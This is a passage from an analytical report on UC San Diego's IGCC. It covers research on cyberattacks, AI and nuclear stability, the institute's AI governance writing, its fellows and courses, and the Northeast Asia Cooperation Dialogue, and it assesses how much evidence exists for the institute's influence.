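CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* identifies that suspicion as the danger, because leaders who fear they have lost the ability to retaliate may fire while they still can. Gartzke and Lindsay consider this possible, but they think a government that learns of its weakness may also choose to compromise, so they worry more about undetected break-ins. No known crisis settles the disagreement, but both sides want states to protect their command systems. CSIS recommends cutting critical systems off from outside networks. Gartzke and Lindsay also recommend backup channels, and want the president and defense secretary to approve any operation to break into such systems. They thought cyberattacks only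 slightly increased the already very small risk of nuclear war.

### Is new technology the cause?

In September 2019, Narang, now IGCC's co-director, edited a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on emerging technologies and strategic stability with Todd Sechser of the University of Virginia and Caitlin Talmadge, then at Georgetown University. They argued against alarm, writing that "very few technologies fundamentally reshape the dynamics of international conflict", and that the effects of the new ones would vary and might even contradict each other.

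Besides the incentives to race for arms and to strike first, they counted a third threat to strategic stability, the incentive to escalate once a war has begun. A technology can weaken one of these incentives and strengthen another. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, summarized what the contributors found:

- Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used a mathematical model of cyber weapons. As both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.
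- Jacquelyn Schneider found that a military that relies on a centralized computer network is dangerous in a crisis. Its rival has a reason to attack the network first, and it has a reason to strike before it loses the network. A more dispersed network reduces both incentives.
- Talmadge studied the Cold War and found that technology alone rarely gave leaders a reason to escalate. It could speed up an escalation that they already had political or military reasons to pursue.
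- Heather Williams thought that arms control could limit the harm from hypersonic glide vehicles, which are fast, maneuverable missile warheads, if the limits were flexible.

Grauer accepted the main conclusion but had three criticisms. The contributors defined strategic stability in different ways, so their findings are hard to combine. They paid too little attention to politics and human error. They also mostly studied one technology at a time, although militaries will use several together.

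That last criticism matters most for nuclear weapons. The danger Gartzke and Lindsay describe comes from combining two things that are each fairly well understood. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, describes a larger combination, in which cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles destroy most of an enemy's nuclear force and missile defenses stop the rest. Even so, Kroenig argues that any forecast must consider geopolitics as well as technology. Talmadge's history also suggests this, but it covers a period when neither superpower had today's cyber weapons or AI.

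IGCC does not appear to have supported the special issue. Its only visible connection is Narang, who listed his post there among his affiliations. Scholars still refer to the editors' work. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in an introduction to newer research on the same subject, use Christopher Chyba's definition of emerging technologies and note that the editors implicitly used a similar one.

### AI in nuclear command and control

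AI could make a nuclear crisis more stable by improving warning of attacks. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, has had false alarms from faulty components and once from a war-training tape that someone mistakenly loaded into the live system. Software that quickly compared many sensors might expose such errors sooner and give leaders more time to think. In August 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said AI could help people analyze large amounts of intelligence. He also said the command had no plans for an automated launch system, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

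The same ability to find patterns could help a state find its rival's hidden weapons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country hides 40 mobile missile launchers and its rival can find and destroy 90 percent of them. Four would survive, perhaps enough to destroy four cities, so a first strike would still be reckless. AI would have to make the search almost perfect to change that. But the country with the launchers cannot know how good the search has become. It may build more launchers or prepare to fire sooner, and either response makes both countries less secure.

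AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide. If one side can find targets and plan a strike in minutes, the other may feel it must decide just as quickly, with less time to discover that a warning is false. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin's introduction, adds the risk that AI advisers will "hallucinate", or produce false information that looks real. Overconfident leaders might then take risks they would otherwise avoid.

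In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch, as Shanahan (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The agreement rules out the simplest danger, a machine that can start a war by itself, but does much less about bad advice. A president with sole control of the decision could still base it on a warning that an AI system had filtered or summarized.

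Leaders' trust in such advice may therefore matter as much as its accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that psychology and organizational behavior will shape nuclear risk more than the technology itself. Horowitz, who also contributed to the 2019 special issue, recommends confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take together to avoid an accidental war.

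IGCC has published little on this subject. The closest piece on its website is *Dispatch from the 2024 STRATCOM Deterrence Symposium* (2024), by IGCC fellows Juljan Krause and Spenser Warren and Livermore's Kimberly Peh. It covers the Strategic Command conference where Cotton spoke, and research the three presented there on how AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons affect strategic stability. They spoke again in March 2025, after Warren had moved to Harvard, at a session recorded in SMA's *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies* (2025).

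### IGCC's writing on AI

In July 2026, IGCC's online "Future of AI" collection had nine items. No title mentioned nuclear weapons, and four mentioned China or the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other items were mostly about how governments should regulate AI.

The oldest item on defense, *How Will the U.S. Meet the Rising Challenge of Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee and Cheung 2021), summarizes a forum on AI and US national security. IGCC held the forum with the Silicon Valley Defense Group and the National Security Innovation Catalyst, an IGCC program that connects inventors, investors and the military. The experts came from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They met before ChatGPT appeared, so the report is now mainly a record of what worried defense experts at the time.

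The most detailed proposal comes from Robert Trager, an Oxford scholar who previously taught at UCLA and has a long association with IGCC. In the IGCC podcast *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?*, Trager (2024) called for three international institutions. One would set safety standards. Another would collect reports from AI developers and the companies that rent them computing power whenever someone trained a very large model. Comparing the reports would expose a developer who split the training between countries to avoid the rules.

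The third would check whether governments were enforcing the standards. Trager's model is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits countries' regulators, who in turn oversee the airlines. The United States can keep out flights from countries that break the organization's rules. Similarly, countries could refuse to buy AI from a government that broke the AI standards, or refuse to sell it chips and other inputs for AI.

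Trager admitted that regulators used a model's size as a measure of risk because they had nothing better. Enforcement would also be harder than in aviation, because the countries with the best AI would be the hardest to punish. He proposed the plan only for civilian AI, so it would not apply to nuclear command and control.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, IGCC postdoctoral fellow Eunji Emily Kim (2026) explains why AI has been difficult to regulate. Kim compares it with the internet, which the US government funded and helped design before companies took it over. But private companies built the leading AI models, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024. Governments therefore know less about where AI is going, and the companies cannot fully predict it either.

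Kim proposes regulating how AI enters society, as governments did with genetically modified crops. Governments decided which products could enter the food supply and who had to prove that they were safe, without trying to run the biotechnology industry. For AI, this would mean rules for its use in public services and infrastructure, and for decisions about jobs, credit and benefits. The comparison works better for products that a regulator can inspect before sale than for a general model whose uses keep changing. The word "vacuum" also overstates the lack of rules. The European Union had already given itself the power to fine AI companies, and Kim's other research found that US states were copying language from federal AI bills, whichever party controlled the state.

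Krause writes about quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small particles for computing, sensing and communication. He argues that the United Nations should follow its resolution on safe AI with one on quantum technology.

### The postdoctoral fellowship

Kim and Krause came to IGCC through its Postdoctoral Fellowship in Technology and International Security. IGCC started the program in 2021 with Livermore and Los Alamos, and Narang directs it. IGCC's *Past Postdoctoral Fellows* names 19 people up to mid-2026, and two more joined in September. The first group studied subjects such as Russian influence operations and why militaries find some innovations hard to adopt.

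The fellows presented their latest research in Washington in April 2026, with the directors of both weapons laboratories in the audience. IGCC's *Postdoc Conference Considers How Policymakers Will Tackle the Risks of Tomorrow* (2026) gives their conclusions but little of their evidence. Two of the findings directly concern nuclear stability.

Sarah Bidgood found that the leaders who chose restraint after the most frightening crises of the Cold War had already believed in arms control and wanted to prevent nuclear war. Her finding challenges the common view that the crises persuaded leaders to pursue arms control. If she is right, a near-disaster caused by AI would not by itself lead governments to restrict its military use.

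Jung Jae Kwon concluded that if South Korea built nuclear weapons, its balance with North Korea would probably be fragile, partly because nuclear and conventional forces would be entangled. For example, an attack on a radar or command post used for conventional war could look like the start of an attack on the nuclear force.

Dominic Brennan's work came closest to combining AI and nuclear security, but he studies nuclear energy. He divides an AI-assisted decision into five stages to find where an algorithm adds or reduces risk: defining the problem, breaking it into parts, simulating it, choosing an algorithm and settling on a solution. Adi Rao worked on forecasting rare international events. Because experts often predict these badly, he combines the results of many studies in a diagram of causes and effects.

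IGCC has six fellows in 2026–27. Kim and Brennan work on AI, while Kwon and Beenish Pervaiz, a new fellow, work on nuclear deterrence. None of the six has announced a project on AI in nuclear command and control.

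## Training, unofficial diplomacy and outreach in Washington

IGCC also tries to affect policy by training young specialists and government staff, bringing together officials from rival powers in Northeast Asia, and helping professors reach policymakers in Washington. It is fairly easy to find out what happened in these programs but much harder to tell what difference they made.

### The nuclear policy course

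Public Policy and Nuclear Threats is a summer course at UC San Diego for graduate students and people early or midway through a career in nuclear security. Participants live together throughout. In 2026 IGCC chose 32 people from nearly 150 applicants. Narang, who directs the course, aims for a roughly even split between those trained in science and those trained in policy, so that each group learns to understand the other's questions.

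IGCC now dates the first course to 2003, although IGCC (2012) gave the year as 2004 in an annual report. The course lasted three weeks in 2012 and 2023, but only 11 days in 2025 and 2026.

Linton Brooks, a former head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, has designed the syllabus for the nuclear policy boot camp since 2008 and gave eight of the 2026 talks. The timetable in IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026) starts with the physical effects of nuclear weapons, deterrence and American policy. Participants then study international inspections, the forces of other nuclear states, and law and ethics. The last few days cover command and control, missile defense, terrorism and intelligence. The course ends with a simulation in which groups work through a scenario like those senior officials face and present their solutions.

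Only one of the 35 main lectures in 2026 was about AI. Andrew Reddie of UC Berkeley gave the 90-minute lecture, "AI and Strategic Stability", on the last day, straight after one on cyber and nuclear weapons. That is not much time for a technology that could affect warning, targeting and command, though the lecturers on those subjects may have discussed AI too.

The weapons laboratories play a large part in the course. Their directors gave the opening and closing addresses in 2026, and nine of the 30 visiting speakers were affiliated with one of the laboratories. Thirteen of the 32 participants came from Los Alamos, an unusually high number according to IGCC. Only one came from a UC campus, Berkeley, so the course currently does little for the university's own students. The syllabus also covered criticism of nuclear weapons, with lectures on the treaty that bans them and on whether abolition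 is still feasible.

More than 550 people have taken the course. They include Kim Budil, the director of Livermore, who IGCC says attended in 2007, and Mira Rapp-Hooper, a former senior White House official. Another is Heather Williams, who runs the nuclear project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and contributed to the 2019 special issue on emerging technologies.

These careers do not show what effect the course had, because some alumni would have reached senior posts without it. IGCC accepts only about one applicant in five, and many of those it accepts already work in the field. A better test would compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place. IGCC has the names it would need for this, having turned away nearly 120 people in 2026 alone. The Senate's reviewers had asked it in 2022 to evaluate its programs.

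There is better evidence that the course creates a lasting professional network, which is one of Narang's aims. Budil and Williams both returned as speakers in 2026. The course also gives some graduates a direct route into the laboratories through a competitive, paid eight-week internship at Los Alamos the following summer, according to IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats*.

### The course on Chinese defense innovation

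IGCC's other main course, which Cheung leads in Washington, teaches junior and mid-level government staff about China's defense industry and technology policy. The 2026 course ran from May 19 to 22. The first day, an introduction for people who knew little about China, cost $500. The other three days cost $4,000 for applicants from government or business and $1,500 for full-time students, according to IGCC's *Executive Training Course on Chinese Defense and Strategic Innovation Policy* (2026).

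The course follows Cheung's research closely. IGCC's *Developments in Chinese Defense and Strategic Innovation and Industrial Base* (2026) says its main subject is how China is mobilizing its resources to catch up with the most advanced military powers within 10 to 20 years. IGCC also lists AI as a topic in its China training. Goodrich teaches a separate session on how China organizes and pays for science. IGCC's *Understanding China's Science and Technology Ambitions* advertises that session to government analysts, researchers and companies.

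This training once had a different audience. In July 2012 IGCC held a three-week workshop in California on technology and national security in China for 24 students, scholars and officials. IGCC emphasized how many of them came from China, including some from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. The present course is mainly for Americans whose job is to understand or compete with China. The change reflects how far US-China relations have deteriorated, but it also gives participants less chance to hear Chinese researchers dispute what their teachers say.

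IGCC's descriptions of the course cover its content, price and intended audience, but not its results. Government offices that pay $4,000 a place presumably find it useful, but this demand does not show that the course has improved anyone's analysis.

### The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue

Diplomats find it hard to explore a compromise in official talks, because others may take anything they say as their government's position. Unofficial talks are meant to avoid this problem. Track 2 talks bring together private experts, such as professors and retired officers. Serving officials also join Track 1.5 talks, but speak only for themselves.

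The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue (NEACD) is a Track 1.5 forum for China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas. Shirk founded it in 1993, with initial funding from the US Energy Department. At the time, the United States dealt with the region mainly through separate alliances with countries such as Japan and South Korea. In addition to these alliances, Shirk wanted the major powers to work together to keep the peace. The Carnegie foundation has since become the main funder, giving more than $3 million over 16 years.

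The main meeting usually lasts two days, and everything said there is off the record. Participants discuss regional security in full sessions and continue over meals. A smaller defense meeting, held since 1997, typically includes a defense ministry official and a serving officer from each country. In IGCC's *Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue* (2026), a review of the program, Shirk recalls telling foreign ministry officials that NEACD could close once the region had an official security forum. They replied that they would still want it, because formal meetings were so constrained.

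The most useful part of NEACD may be the conversations outside its full sessions. American and North Korean officials met separately after the 2004 meeting in California and during the 2012 meeting in Dalian, China. At the 2024 meeting in Tokyo, Jung Pak, the senior American official for North Korea, met China's envoy for Korean affairs. Pak raised North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and urged China to stop sending back North Korean asylum seekers. Governments have thus used NEACD for real diplomacy, but the review does not report that any of these meetings changed a country's policy.

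North Korea is the only one of the six member countries that has missed meetings. It helped plan the dialogue in July 1993, then stayed away until 2002. Observers thought it feared becoming the center of attention. It attended nine meetings between 2002 and 2016 and has attended none since, although IGCC still invites it.

### Two claims about the dialogue

On its website, IGCC calls NEACD "the precedent for the Six Party Talks", the official negotiations over North Korea's nuclear program from 2003 to 2009. This is true in the limited sense that NEACD had included the same six countries in one plan ten years earlier. The two were also closely connected. North Korea attended an NEACD meeting in Qingdao, China, weeks before the first round of the official talks in August 2003. In April 2006 the chief negotiators of the United States and both Koreas attended NEACD's meeting in Tokyo, where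 specialists from Livermore, the State Department and a Chinese academy discussed how to verify a nuclear agreement.

None of this shows that NEACD caused the Six Party Talks. North Korea had attended only one regular NEACD meeting before 2003. Its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that January made negotiations urgent, and the six countries were the obvious ones to include. The talks also had a more direct forerunner, a meeting of the United States, China and North Korea in Beijing in April 2003. In *Rival Blocs?*, a post on IGCC's blog, Shingler (2026) is more careful than the website and writes only that NEACD "is said to have formed the basis" for the talks. The claim would be much stronger if the officials who set up the talks had said they took the idea from NEACD.

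IGCC's web page for the project, *Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue*, also still calls NEACD "the only ongoing channel of informal communication among the six countries". The page links to the 2026 review, which shows that North Korea last attended in 2016. NEACD is now a channel among five countries with an open invitation to the sixth. Mongolia, whose request to join NEACD failed in the early 2000s, started a competing unofficial forum, the Ulaanbaatar Dialogue, in 2014, and North Koreans have attended that too.

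In its review, IGCC says it is "not possible to know for certain" whether NEACD has made war less likely. Military openness is one of the few things it has tried to measure. Since 2011 it has published an index that ranks the six countries on such things as whether they disclose their defense budgets, report to the United Nations and allow legislators to oversee the armed forces. The 2019 edition found a significant decline in openness, and the next, presented in 2022, found a modest improvement. The index cannot show whether NEACD caused these changes.

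### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

The September 2025 meeting in Singapore was the 33rd by the review's count and the 35th according to Ryan (2025) in *What Era Are We In?*. It opened during the military parade in Beijing that Cheung later cited as evidence of China's military progress. The United States, Russia, South Korea and Japan sent foreign ministry officials, and China sent the acting head of its embassy in Singapore.

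Participants argued over whether China wanted to replace the United States as the leading power. Chinese participants denied it, and one compared allies to stray cats that are hard to herd. Others doubted that the United States would risk its cities to defend Japan or South Korea. A South Korean cited a poll in which 75 percent of the public wanted the country to have nuclear weapons, and a Japanese participant suggested that Japan would follow. According to Ryan, one of the more hopeful discussions was about confidence-building measures.

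The next meeting was in Seoul on July 23 and 24, 2026, after a day of defense talks. Participants discussed the war against Iran, the future of American alliances and the use of trade as a weapon. They also debated whether to give up on disarming North Korea, which has an estimated 60 nuclear warheads, and aim for a freeze instead. Some considered disarmament unrealistic, while others feared that abandoning the goal would wreck the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

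The Seoul meeting also raised the question of whether NEACD had failed. Shirk told the participants that a main objective had always been to prevent two hostile blocs in the region, and that "it looks like we do have two hostile blocs". Da Wei, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was less gloomy. In *A Sea of Uncertainty*, an episode of IGCC's podcast (Da, Greitens, Suzuki and others, 2026), he said he thought the danger had eased slightly in two years because American relations with China and Russia were stabilizing. Shingler reports that Shirk still believes individuals can change history, while Cheung puts more weight on long-term forces that are hard to change. If Cheung is right, the formation of blocs is weak evidence of how well IGCC ran the dialogue, but such a dialogue can also achieve less than Shirk, its founder, hoped.

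AI does not seem to have been a major subject at either meeting. Ryan does not mention it, and Shingler's account of Seoul discusses technology mainly in terms of American limits on chip sales and China's response. On the podcast, Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo named AI among the technologies that are changing warfare in Ukraine and that Japan may use to defend itself. NEACD would be a natural place to discuss AI's military risks. At the defense meeting, for example, American and Chinese officers could discuss what the Biden–Xi agreement on nuclear launches requires, without committing their governments.

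### Washington

IGCC opened its current Washington office in 2021, at the UC Washington Center. It had an office in the same building in 2012, with a representative who arranged briefings for UC faculty. That earlier presence seems to have lapsed, since a review forwarded by Horwitz said that IGCC aimed to "reestablish" one. The current office is a base for the postdoctoral fellows and for UC scholars who want to meet officials.

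Part of IGCC's work in Washington is teaching professors how to be useful to government. On May 19, 2026, it hosted a session for nine UC faculty members who were in the city for a week on a university fellowship. Cheung, Reddie and Cecilia Farfán-Méndez, an expert on organized crime, explained how to present research to policymakers. Reddie advised the fellows to be brief and clear because officials have little time. UC's federal relations staff described the pressure on research funding. Most of the fellows worked on subjects such as nursing, mental health and immigration, so the session served the university more than IGCC's own work on security.

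IGCC also publishes short policy briefs and a podcast, *Talking Policy*. Between 2019 and March 2024 it counted 343 academic publications and 76 for wider audiences. Some of its work starts with a request from Washington. The US Institute of Peace, for example, originally commissioned the 2025 report containing Cheung's latest account of China's technology model. At a workshop in Washington in June 2025, Cheung, Naughton and others assessed China's industrial policy and showed new databases for studying it, according to IGCC's *The State of Chinese Innovation and Industrial Policy in the Mid-2020s*.

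Cheung has also advised Congress more directly, testifying in 2023 before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China. According to the commission's biography of him, he had testified twice before, most recently in 2010. An invitation to testify shows that the commission respects his expertise, but it hears many witnesses and does not have to accept their advice.

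The best example of an official document using IGCC research comes from the same commission. In April 2012 IGCC held two conferences on China and cybersecurity for Chinese, American and British specialists, one of them with the US Naval War College. Lindsay, then a postdoctoral scholar at IGCC, wrote the conference report, which IGCC says the commission cited in that year's report to Congress. The citation is evidence that the commission used the work, but not that the work changed its recommendations or led to a law. Klor's study of house demolitions may have had more effect, though on a court in Israel.

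IGCC's most ambitious plan for Washington was the proposed $9 million-a-year teaching consortium, which Cheung developed with an Air Force office to change what the American armed forces teach. The Silicon Valley Defense Group's page *Public-Private Partnership to Reimagine Defense Innovation Education* describes a ten-year effort, led by the group and UC San Diego, with new courses and PhD programs.

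The plan was part of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2022. Congress passed the final bill in December 2021, so the Senate's reviewers were out of date when they described the proposal as pending in June 2022. The plan probably never went ahead on the scale Cheung wanted. In March 2024 IGCC listed only two training programs, the nuclear course and the China course.
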